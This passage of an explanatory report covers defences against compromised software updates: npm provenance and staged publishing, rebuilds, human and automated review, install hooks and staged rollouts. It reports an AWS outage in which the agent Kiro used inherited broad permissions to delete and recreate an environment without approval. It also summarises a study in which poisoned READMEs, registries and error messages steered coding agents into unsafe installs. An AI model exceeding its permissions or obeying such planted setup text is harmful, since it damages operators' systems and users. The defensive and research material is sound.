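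SLSA Build Level 2, which npm's provenance meets, requires a hosted build system to sign the build record. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot tamper with another's cache and that build steps cannot access the signing secrets. Several reports said the TanStack packages met Level 3, an error the SLSA project has corrected. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the Level 3 rules do forbid the attacker's route. Those rules would not help if a maintainer merged malicious source code, because an isolated build would still package it.

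GitHub (2026) has since limited how less trusted jobs can change a shared cache. It also introduced staged publishing on npm, which holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. The TanStack attacker had the build job's token but no maintainer's second factor, so mandatory staging would have held the releases back unless a maintainer approved them by mistake.

### Rebuilding a package from its source

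Rebuilding the package on a separate system and comparing the results can also expose a hijacked build. The malware added a large extra file to the malicious TanStack packages, so a clean rebuild would not have matched them.

*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such a comparison works for 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI, Crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems. The study's program uses public information to find each package's source commit and build tools, rebuilds the package and compares it with the published file. It accepts differences that don't affect the running code, such as timestamps and documentation.

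Between 53% and 87% of the completed rebuilds matched, depending on the registry. Most mismatches had harmless causes, such as a different version of a build tool. A gate that refused every mismatch would block between 13% and 47% of the packages it rebuilt. Rebuilding is more practical for a short list of critical packages, where someone can investigate each difference.

### Red Hat and later cases

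Three weeks after the TanStack attack, malicious versions of more than 30 Red Hat packages appeared on npm, also with valid provenance. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, traced them to an employee's compromised GitHub account. The attacker used the account to add a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches, bypassing code review. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that npm accepted the releases because trusted publishing checked the workflow's file name but not its branch.

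Unlike TanStack's records, these contained a clue, because they correctly named the temporary branches. A user who accepted only releases from Red Hat's normal release branch would have rejected the compromised updates.

In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported valid provenance on all ten malicious versions of another package. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) described a further case in September. But attackers still use stolen tokens too. Endor Labs verified 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages in one campaign. It began with popular packages such as keyv and then spread, typically through stolen tokens and without provenance, so checking for a missing record is still worthwhile where a package normally has one.

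### The npm trusted publishing flaw of October 2026

On October 13, 2026, news outlets reported a flaw that let an outsider gain trusted status on npm without breaking into anything. Researchers at Bloom Security, who named it SlugFest, found that npm identified a trusted repository by its name, such as `shop/payments`. npm did not check the permanent number that GitHub also gives every repository and includes in the identity token.

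If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old name could become available. Anyone could then register it, add a workflow with the right file name and publish new versions of the package. Bloom carried out the whole attack on one of its own packages, and the resulting release had valid provenance. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages. Together they had just over a million downloads a month, an average of several hundred each, so most were probably minor.

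The flaw affected only trusted publishing settings that had never produced a release, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). After the first release, npm tied the setting to the permanent number. This condition limits the danger, but it also weakens pnpm's rule, because earlier versions of such a package may have had no record at all. The hijacked release would then count as better documented than the genuine ones.

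Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub last replied on July 8 and didn't answer six later messages. On October 2, GitHub announced that a new trusted publishing setting expires unless it is used to publish a release within 48 hours. Golan Myers, a Bloom researcher, told Zorz that nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

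Bloom argues that AI agents make such flaws more dangerous, and estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on a developer's. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, adds that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. This shows that agents do choose exposed packages, but Adebayo doesn't claim that the version was malicious.

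### Who has these records, and who checks them

Few packages carry provenance. Solarin and colleagues found it on 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro found it on 43% of npm packages and 40% of PyPI packages, but he sampled packages with regular releases, often published through automated builds. The shop's dependencies may resemble his samples more than a registry's average package. Even so, requiring provenance for every package would probably reject more than half of the shop's dependencies.

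Package managers don't enforce these checks by default. pnpm's rule is still optional in its newest versions, and npm users have to run a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, to verify provenance. Trusted and staged publishing are also optional, and their adoption is uneven (InfoQ, 2026). A coding agent that runs `npm install` gets only the checks that npm performs, so the project's developers have to add a hook or a stricter package manager setting.

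Skills, tool servers and system prompts appear to have nothing comparable in general use. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) proposes signing AI packages to prove which registry distributed them. This would stop an attacker from passing off a public package as a company's private one of the same name, but it would not have exposed the Paperclip skills, because users got those from the directory they intended to use.

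Sigstore can sign any file, so a publisher could already sign a skill's whole folder. The agent platform would then have to refuse unsigned changes. A company can protect its own system prompts by storing them in a repository, approving each change and having the orchestrator load only versions with an approved hash. A tool server that somebody else runs gives the user no file to check. The user can record the tool descriptions the server sends and block the server when they change, but the server's owner can change what a tool does without changing its description.

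## Can a human or an automated reviewer stop a compromised update before it runs?

A valid build record shows where a release came from, but someone still has to judge what it contains. The maintainer can review it before the registry distributes it, a project that uses the package can review it before adopting the new version, and an operator can review it before it runs on live systems. Most of the evidence on human approval comes from users of AI coding agents, while the tests of automated scanners used ordinary Python packages.

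| Who approves | What they see | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer, before release | Name, version, publisher and hash, plus the finished package if they download it | Whether the package matches the source code |
| The project, before adoption | The new version number, changed lockfile lines, release notes and test results | The code of the new version and of its transitive dependencies |
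| The operator, before it runs | A command or a summary of the deployment | What install scripts do and what the code downloads later |

### Approval by the maintainer

npm's staged publishing adds a check at the earliest of these points. It became generally available on May 22, 2026, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), and works like this:

1. The build system runs `npm stage publish`, which uploads the finished package to a queue. Nobody can install it yet.
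2. A maintainer looks at the entry on npm's website or downloads the package to inspect it.
3. The maintainer approves it with a second factor, and npm makes the version public.

According to InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available, Adding a Human Approval Step* (2026), staging itself needs no second factor and accepts any type of token, so automated builds can still run unattended. An attacker with a stolen token could add a release to the queue but not approve it.

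Staging is optional, however, and anyone with a token that permits an ordinary `npm publish` can bypass the queue. GitHub recommends restricting a project's trusted publishing to staging, which makes npm reject direct releases from that workflow. The project also has to revoke its old tokens, as the Cline case showed.

Maintainers have an advantage over later reviewers because they know whether a release is due. Knowing this might have exposed the Cline release. The TanStack releases would have been harder to spot because they appeared just after a maintainer had started the release job. A maintainer expecting a new version would have had to compare the package with the previous one to notice the large extra file.

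npm is also gradually introducing batch approval, which could weaken the check. npm's *Staged publishing* says that a maintainer can approve up to 100 versions with a single second-factor check, as long as each belongs to a different package. If the malicious TanStack releases were two versions of each package, a maintainer could have released all 84 with two checks. Batches save time for projects that release many packages together, but they also make it easier to miss one that does not belong.

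Staged publishing depends on maintainers being honest and controlling their own devices. The axios attacker, who controlled the lead maintainer's computer, might also have been able to approve a staged release.

### What a version change shows

A reviewer of an update to axios 1.14.1 would have seen a new version number and, in the lockfile, a new entry for plain-crypto-js, which was the main warning sign. To learn more, the reviewer would have had to open plain-crypto-js as published on npm. Reading a project's source code on GitHub is no substitute, because the repository may not contain the malicious release. In the agent-framework case, it had no matching release.

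Few teams could read everything an update brings in. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a 2019 finding that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. It also cites research in which developers judged dependencies by reputation instead of reviewing the code.

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how often people merge update requests without reading them. The share merged by auto-merge tools is only a partial measure, because it leaves out requests that a person approved unread.

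### How often people approve an agent's requests

When a coding agent asks permission to run a command, the operator sees the text of the command, and `npm install some-package` looks the same whether the newest version is clean or compromised. After many such requests, people stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

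Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each coding session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

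The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, in which an automated classifier checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone.

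Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful. Both results are still probably too favorable for compromised updates, because the danger in the experiment was visible in the command, whereas in a compromised update it is hidden inside a package.

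Some users have stopped reviewing individual commands. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. This suggests that people think harder about one request covering a whole task than about one command in a long series. The 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger, since they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

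### Approving only high-impact changes

If reviewers become less attentive as requests accumulate, unnecessary requests make important ones easier to miss. A team can let routine changes pass through automatic gates and ask a person only about those that could do serious harm. Fewer requests won't be enough, because even the testers' early refusal rate was only 17%. Each request also has to include useful information, such as any new dependencies or install scripts and a comparison of the old and new packages.

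*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) similarly advises organizations to sort an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval for high-impact actions. Under the guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the guidance on May 1 as joint advice with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

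One example in the guidance is an agent that installs security patches and can write to almost any file on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. Requiring approval for the patch would not have prevented the harm, which came from deleting the logs. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and giving agents no write access to logs.

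The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Using several agents may add less protection than expected if they run on the same model and read the same misleading text. The agencies give no data on how well human approval works, and they acknowledge that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. For now, they recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most unsupervised deployment to production.

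A version number is a poor guide to an update's impact. Under semantic versioning, axios 1.14.1 was a bug fix and Cline 2.3.0 added minor features. Sorting updates by the agencies' criteria might instead lead to rules like these:

| Change | Reason | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Routine update to a tool in a sandbox without credentials | There is little to steal, and the change is easy to undo | Automatic checks |
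| Routine update to a production library, with no new scripts or dependencies | It reaches more systems but shows no warning signs | Automatic checks after a cooldown |
| Update that adds an install script or an unfamiliar dependency | The Cline and axios releases each did one of these | A person compares the packages |
| Update that runs in a job with publishing or signing keys | A team can replace stolen keys but can't undo what a thief does with them first | A person, every time |
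| Skill or prompt that an orchestrator sends to all agents | One mistake reaches every agent | A person, before distribution |
| Change to the gates or to an agent's permissions | It could switch off the other checks | Two people |

A rule that flags only new scripts and dependencies would have missed the agent-framework releases, whose malware ran from a `.pth` file. The list of warning signs should therefore include any new file that can run automatically.

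### Amazon's sign-off rules

Reports in early 2026 said Amazon had tightened approval for AI-assisted changes after several outages. The outages came from faulty changes, not compromised updates, but one of them shows how an approval rule can fail.

According to the Financial Times, as relayed by Gizmodo, Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused an AWS outage in December 2025 when it decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it had inherited the unusually broad permissions of the engineer it was working with, so it could make this change without approval. AWS called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", according to The Stack, and said the outage affected a single service. AWS also introduced mandatory peer review for production access.

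Amazon disputes a later report about its retail business. In March 2026 its shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor until someone deleted the reference. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the newspaper also said that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes.

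Amazon told Fortune that it has no such requirement, so the retail sign-off rule remains a disputed report, although AWS has confirmed its peer-review rule. In its published reply, Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. According to Amazon, an engineering team made an error, and the company's systems let the effects spread further than they should have.

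The Kiro case suggests giving an agent its own account with its own limits. If the agent uses an engineer's account, any approval rule that exempts the engineer exempts the agent too.

### CHASE, a scanner built from language models

Scanners don't get tired, and they can examine the published package itself. Toda and Mori (2026), in *CHASE*, describe a system that uses several language models to analyze packages from PyPI:

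1. A supervisor model examines the code that runs when someone installs or imports the package, and draws up a plan.
2. One worker model decodes hidden code and can run pieces of it in a sandbox.
3. Another worker downloads files that the code links to and looks up suspicious addresses in a threat database.
4. The supervisor revises its plan after each result, then writes a report with a verdict.

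Conventional programs handle tasks such as decryption and hashing because language models often make mistakes with long random strings. The models are small enough to run on a single graphics processor, which keeps the cost down.

Toda and Mori tested CHASE on 500 known malicious packages and 2,500 harmless ones. On the first attempt, it flagged 492 of the malicious packages and ran out of time on the other eight. It wrongly flagged two of the 2,475 harmless packages it finished (0.08%), both because their code was insecure. Within two more attempts, it correctly classified every package that had timed out. The median analysis took 4.5 minutes.

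CHASE checks only a package's setup file, its main file and the files that the main file imports. Toda and Mori estimate that this could miss the 12.4% of malicious packages that hide their code elsewhere. CHASE would not have checked the `.pth` file in agent-framework.

The test also provides little evidence about compromised updates in particular. Toda and Mori's examples are packages created to deliver malware, such as ethereim, whose name imitates ethereum. A compromised update may add a few harmful lines to a large, legitimate package, and Toda and Mori report no separate result for such cases. AI reviewers can also be misled by what they read, including text that an attacker wrote to influence the verdict.

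### What an alarm means when malicious releases are rare

Toda and Mori ran two other scanners on the same packages. GuardDog, which uses fixed rules, caught 85.4% of the malicious ones and raised 206 false alarms among 2,500 harmless ones. MalGuard, which trains a conventional classifier on features chosen with the help of a language model, caught 92.2% and raised about 13 false alarms, judging by its published accuracy. There seems to be no independent comparison of malware scanners from 2026 to check these results against.

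One in six packages in the test was malicious. Among real releases, the share is far smaller, so a much larger proportion of alarms will be false. If *p* is the share of releases that are malicious, *r* the share of those that a scanner catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

***p*·*r* / (*p*·*r* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)**

Suppose that one release in 10,000 is malicious. Out of 100,000 releases, ten are then malicious, and the scanners' test results would lead to these numbers:

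| Scanner | Malicious releases caught | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | 8.5 | about 8,240 | 1 in 970 |
| MalGuard | 9.2 | about 520 | 1 in 57 |
| CHASE | 9.8 | about 80 | 1 in 9 |

CHASE's false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only two false alarms. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%, or about 10 to 290 false alarms per 100,000 releases.

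At the same rate, if the online shop takes in 2,000 new releases a year, including transitive dependencies, it would receive one malicious release every five years. In that time, GuardDog would raise about 820 false alarms and CHASE about eight. A developer who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms will probably dismiss the real one too, much as Anthropic's testers became less careful after 50 requests.

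Scanning everything with CHASE would also be slow. Even with ten analyses running at once, one of the study's machines would need about a month to process 100,000 releases. Toda and Mori suggest using a faster scanner first and sending only suspicious packages to CHASE. But CHASE would then never see a malicious package that the first scanner had cleared. With GuardDog as the first scanner, the two scanners together could catch at most 85.4% of malicious packages.

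A project with a cooldown can hold a flagged release until someone has investigated it, instead of blocking it permanently. A false alarm then delays the release and takes some staff time.

### Allowlists and blocked install scripts

Fixed rules do not depend on a model's judgment or a person's attention. An allowlist permits only named packages and versions, so it blocks any release that nobody has approved. The joint government guidance recommends one for agents' tools, with regular checks that the approved versions are still secure. An allowlist can't correct a mistaken approval, and someone has to keep it up to date or the project will fall behind on security fixes.

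Blocking install scripts removes one of the most common ways for malware to start. npm's `ignore-scripts` setting would have stopped the harmful scripts in the Cline and axios releases. It does not stop malware that waits until an application loads the package. Some legitimate packages need an install script to compile part of their code, so a project usually has to allow exceptions.

npm can also restrict where packages come from. Since version 11.15.0, it has had separate settings to refuse packages from Git repositories, web addresses, local files and local folders. All four sources were allowed by default in that version, though GitHub planned to refuse Git sources by default in version 12. These settings leave the ordinary registry open, which is where the compromised axios release appeared.

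### A hook that checks each installation

Bagmar and Saraf tested whether coding agents notice when a project's setup instructions lead to an unsafe package. They edited only files such as the README, the list of required packages or an error message. They then asked agents to set up the project and didn't mention security. The tests covered nine combinations of seven models and four harnesses, the programs that run a model as an agent.

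Several attacks used an option in pip, Python's standard package installer, that adds a second registry. When a package is in both registries, pip installs the highest version it finds. An attacker who controls the second registry can therefore offer version 99.0.0 of a popular package, and pip will install it instead of the genuine one.

The table totals the runs from all nine combinations for six of the attacks. An agent succeeded only if it avoided or reported the problem before installing anything.

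| Attack | Runs in which the agent succeeded | Fixed hook |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 | Caught |
| Plausible variant, such as azurecore for azure-core | 217 of 270 | Caught |
| Untrusted registry on the local machine | 17 of 90 | Caught |
| Untrusted registry named in the requirements file | 25 of 90 | Caught |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 | Caught |
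| Error message that recommends a package | 90 of 90 | Missed |

The results depended on the harness as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided the local registry in all 10 runs with Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 with GitHub's Copilot CLI. With an external registry, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better in Copilot CLI, with 10 successes out of 10 compared with none in Claude Code. A team can't assume that a model that did well in one product will do as well in another.

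Warnings often came too late to prevent installation. In Claude Code, Opus named the known vulnerability in 28 of 30 runs, but only after installing the package. A developer can still replace a vulnerable version at that point, but malware in an install script would already have run. Security instructions helped only with the danger they covered. Telling OpenAI's Codex models to check package sources raised detection of the hidden registry from 0% to as much as 93%, but detection of the vulnerable version stayed at zero.

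The hook is about 400 lines of Python and runs before Claude Code executes a `pip install` command. It checks for misspelled names, packages that don't exist, very new packages, untrusted registries, registries hidden in requirements files, altered pip settings and known vulnerabilities. If any check fails, the hook blocks the command.

The hook caught 10 of the 11 attack scenarios. It missed the one in which an error message recommended a package, because the package existed on PyPI and nothing in the command showed where the suggestion had come from. The agents caught that attack every time, so the hook and the model each caught attacks the other missed. When Bagmar and Saraf ran the hook's name and source checks on the 1,000 most-downloaded PyPI packages, the checks wrongly flagged five, including tomli, whose name is one letter away from toml.

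The score of 10 out of 11 shows that the hook works as designed, but Bagmar and Saraf built it for these same scenarios, so it may do worse against new ones. It also misses installations that don't use the `pip install` command. Sharma and colleagues add that, unlike their own hook, YUL, it doesn't check versions that an agent writes directly into a project's files.

Most compromised updates would probably get past these checks. The malicious agent-framework releases had the right name, came from the official registry and had no advisory when they appeared. To have a good chance of blocking them, the hook would need to check the age of each release, not just the age of the package.

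### Checks on an agent's own instructions

Rules files, prompts and skills need checks too. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) surveyed 10,008 public repositories and found that about 10% of the configuration files, which included build workflows, were exact copies of files in other repositories. A bad instruction can therefore spread through copying, and no registry can withdraw the copies. Fewer than 1% of the agent configuration files appeared to set any permissions, though the method for detecting them was unreliable.

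Madatha's system, Rel(AI)Build, applies fixed checks to these files. Before it installs a set of agent instructions, it checks their hash against the recorded hash. It assigns each agent one of five permission levels and rejects, for example, a read-only agent that requests shell access. Hooks block commands associated with past attacks, such as downloading a script and running it immediately. A person must approve the specification, the design, the work before release and the final merge.

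In tests, the system caught all 45 violations Madatha had prepared: 10 altered files, 15 excessive permissions and 20 forbidden commands or file paths. Madatha says these tests only confirm that each check works as written and provide no evidence about its effect in real use. By default, any program running under the same user account can also read the key that seals the list of installed files and use it to forge the seal. That could include a compromised agent with shell access.

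Rel(AI)Build also measures how far a prompt has changed since a person last reviewed it. It divides the number of distinct words the two versions share by the number that appear in either, and treats a score of 0.80 or more as low risk. A prompt with 200 distinct words scores 200/210, or 0.95, after ten new words are added. Ten words are enough to tell an agent to send customer records to an outside address, so a gate for prompts should require approval for every change, however small.

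## How does a staged rollout limit the damage, and when does it fail?

A compromised update that gets past scanners and reviewers does less damage if only a few systems receive it at first. In a staged rollout, a company deploys a change to a small group of systems, watches them for a set period (the bake time), and continues to larger groups only if no problem appears. Engineers developed this method to catch honest mistakes, but an attacker can design an update so that no problem appears during the bake time. Most of the evidence for staged rollouts comes from faulty updates in conventional automation.

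### How a rollout proceeds

Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the first group the canary and compares it with a control group that still runs the old version. In Google's example, a new version of a web service fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. A rise that small is easy to miss, so monitoring has to count errors separately for each version. If the canary does much worse than the control, the deployment system stops the rollout and restores the old version.

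Amazon has described its own procedure in detail. Clare Liguori's 2020 article *Automating safe, hands-off deployments*, which AWS (2021) included in comments to the US standards agency NIST, follows a code change after a colleague has approved it. The change runs in several test environments, then goes out in waves to Amazon's regions, which are separate geographic clusters of data centers:

| Wave | Where the change goes | Minimum bake time afterward |
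|---|---|---|
| 1 | One region with little traffic | 12 hours |
| 2 | One busy region | 2 to 4 hours |
| 3 | Three regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| 4 | Up to 12 regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| 5 | All remaining regions | 2 to 4 hours |

Each wave starts with a "one-box" stage, in which the change runs on a single machine or container for at least an hour. That machine or container usually handles at most 10% of the requests in its area. The system then typically replaces no more than a third of a region's machines at a time. A change takes about four or five business days to reach every region.

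Nobody watches most of these deployments. An alarm monitors failed requests, response times, processor load and logged errors. If it goes off during a rollout or the bake time, the system reinstalls the previous version automatically. The one-box stage has its own alarm because its errors would barely change the regional figures. The bake time can also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests of a certain type, since few faults show up on an idle machine. New deployments don't start at night, on weekends or while an alarm is active.

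Amazon's pipelines upgrade software libraries at least once a week, so they could pick up a compromised release. npm removed the malicious axios version after three hours, when it would still have been in testing or in the first wave. A staged rollout therefore protects later waves much as a cooldown would, provided that someone notices that the public warning applies to the rollout and stops it.

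A staged rollout starts after the build, too late to protect the build machine from a malicious install script. Amazon runs its builds without network access, which would keep such a script from downloading more malware or sending out any secrets it found.

### CrowdStrike's content update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software runs a program called a sensor on customers' computers. According to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it did not stage "Rapid Response Content", the data files that tell the sensor which suspicious behavior to look for.

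At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty content file. More than eight million devices had crashed by the time it withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. This was an error, not an attack.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the file passed the company's tests. A definition listed 21 input fields for one type of rule, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. One of the new rules required comparing that field's value, so the sensor tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed. The program that checked content files missed the problem because it was also written to expect 21 values.

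Releasing the file to a small group first would almost certainly have exposed this fault, because affected machines crashed soon after loading it. Keeping the sensor one version behind did not protect a machine if the older version also had the mismatch, because the content file arrived separately.

Withdrawing the file didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike estimated that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online on July 29, ten days later. Automatic rollback works only if the affected machine can still start and receive the old version.

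CrowdStrike has since added test deployments for this content and now releases it to successively larger groups, with time between stages to watch for problems. Customers can also choose when and where to install it. The company corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check the list's length before reading from it.

### Cloudflare's failures of November and December 2025

Cloudflare delivers and filters traffic for many websites. Two errors in its configuration caused large outages less than three weeks apart, and the company ruled out an attack in both cases.

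Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage of November 18 to a file that lists the traits its model uses to detect bots. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new copy to every machine in its network. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions, which made the query return duplicate rows. The file grew past a limit of 200 traits, and the software that routed traffic crashed when it loaded the file.

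Customers' traffic was failing by 11:28. Engineers stopped distributing new files at 14:24, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06. The outage affected X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other services, according to ThousandEyes (2025).

Cloudflare rolled out the permission change to one part of the database cluster at a time, but it sent the resulting file to the whole network at once. Every five minutes, the network received either a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the cluster ran the query. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Staging a change at its source is therefore not enough if a later step distributes the result everywhere at once. An orchestrator that builds its agents' prompts from a shared database could fail in the same way.

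The outage of December 5 began with an urgent security fix, according to Cloudflare (2025). Engineers were gradually enlarging a memory buffer so that the company's firewall could protect customers from a critical flaw in React, a popular web framework. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger buffer, so the engineers switched the tool off through a global configuration system that didn't roll changes out in stages. The change triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

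The change went out at 08:47 and had reached Cloudflare's whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50. Waiting five minutes after updating the first group of machines could therefore have contained the error, but only if the error appeared in that group. It affected websites that used both an older version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software and a particular set of firewall rules, so a first group that ran only the newer version would not have revealed it.

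Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on May 1 that the company had finished its response to the two outages. A new system, Snapstone, bundles configuration changes into packages, releases them gradually and reverses them if monitoring detects a problem. Cloudflare says this now applies to internal configuration changes "in most cases". If a machine can't read a new bot-detection file, it keeps using the old one. The company says the November error would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

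### Why configuration skips the stages

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both staged their software but sent certain data files and settings everywhere at once. They did this partly for speed, because CrowdStrike's content and Cloudflare's bot-detection file have to keep up with attackers' changing methods. Cloudflare's customers also expect their own settings to take effect immediately. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that a new security rule reaches 90% of the company's servers within seconds, and that its engineers used the same system for internal changes.

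A data file can crash the program that reads it, but configuration can still seem less dangerous than code. CrowdStrike stresses that its content files are neither code nor a driver. Staging also takes time and effort. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* notes that the work is invisible when it succeeds, and argues that smaller companies may not need staging because it slows product development.

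After the outages, Cloudflare concluded that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". Amazon sends runtime settings through a separate pipeline with the same safety mechanisms it uses for code.

An agent's prompts, skills and permissions need staged rollouts at least as much as code does, though they are easy to treat as configuration because an operator can change them without releasing new software.

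### How likely a first group is to reveal a problem

Let *p* be the chance that one system with a bad update shows a visible symptom during the bake time, and let *n* be the number of systems in the first group. The chance that one system shows nothing is 1 − *p*. If the systems behave independently, the chance that all of them show nothing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one symptom is therefore

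**1 − (1 − *p*)^*n***

| Systems in the first group | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | over 99% | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 63% |

If each system that receives a bad update has a probability *p* of showing symptoms during the bake time (the wait before the next stage), a 95% chance of detection takes about 3/*p* systems. That is 60 systems if *p* is 0.05 and 3,000 if it is 0.001. For the CrowdStrike file, *p* was close to 1, so a handful of computers would have been enough. If symptoms appear at a steady rate, doubling the bake time helps as much as doubling the number of systems.

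The formula overstates the chance of detection when all the systems in the group would miss the same fault, as a group running only Cloudflare's newer software would have in December. It also counts any symptom as a detection, although healthy systems sometimes fail too. If 2% of healthy systems fail during the bake time for unrelated reasons, a group of 50 has a 64% chance of at least one failure even when the update is harmless. The deployment system therefore has to check whether the updated group has more failures than the control group, which takes a larger sample. According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, a canary is large enough to reveal a fivefold rise in crashes but too small to reveal subtle differences.

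### SolarWinds and updates that stay quiet

A malicious update may cause no visible symptoms during the bake time. With the compromised Cline release, for example, error rates and response times would have looked normal.

The SolarWinds attack of 2020 shows how far an attacker can take this. The attackers put a backdoor, which investigators named SUNBURST, into a signed update of Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor their networks. Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020), in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details*, describe the checks it made before contacting the attackers:

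1. It stayed inactive until its file was at least 12 to 14 days old, with the exact limit chosen at random.
2. It read the name of the organization's Windows network and stopped if the name contained certain text, such as "test", "lab.local" or "solarwinds".
3. It confirmed that the computer could look up a SolarWinds internet address.
4. It searched for security and analysis tools. If it found certain programs, it paused and tried again later, and it set some security services not to start after the next reboot.

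A rollout that took Amazon's usual four or five business days would have finished before SUNBURST contacted anyone. Two weeks of bake time at every stage would delay each update considerably, and the next attacker could make the malware wait longer. SUNBURST would have stayed hidden on a network with "test" in its name, however long the bake time. The first group should therefore include production machines with ordinary names and settings, which malware can't easily recognize as test systems.

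The attackers also chose which organizations to pursue after SUNBURST's first messages identified them, according to Unit 42. iTnews' *Microsoft details "incredible effort" to hide by SolarWinds hackers* reports Microsoft's finding that the attackers had built separate tools for each victim. If attackers pursue one customer in 200, chosen at random, a vendor's first group of 20 customers has a less than 10% chance of including a target. Attackers could also deliberately avoid early adopters.

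Eckels and colleagues believe that SUNBURST's checks helped it escape detection for seven months.

### Signals of a malicious update

To catch such an update, the monitoring has to compare the first group's behavior with the control group's. Useful signals include new network connections, credentials used from an unfamiliar place, changed permissions and disabled security services. The axios malware contacted its server from infected computers, so an alarm for new destinations would have had a good chance of catching it in a first group.

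SUNBURST also left such traces once it became active. It looked up addresses under avsvmcloud.com, a domain that Orion had no legitimate reason to contact. Palo Alto Networks' security team observed one of these lookups from the company's Orion server on September 29, 2020, more than two months before the attack became public. But legitimate updates also contact new addresses, and SUNBURST disguised its later traffic as Orion's usage reports.

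Blocking connections is more reliable than raising an alarm, and AWS recommends networks that refuse every connection not explicitly allowed. A team can also leave a decoy password on machines in the first group. No legitimate program needs it, so any attempt to use it is strong evidence of theft.

Rollback restores the old software but doesn't recover stolen secrets. After a suspected compromise, the team should disconnect the first group, revoke its credentials and keep at least one machine unchanged for investigators. Eckels and colleagues warn that the attackers may have gone further even where SUNBURST was deactivated. A small first group makes the cleanup easier, but only if it doesn't share its credentials with the other groups.

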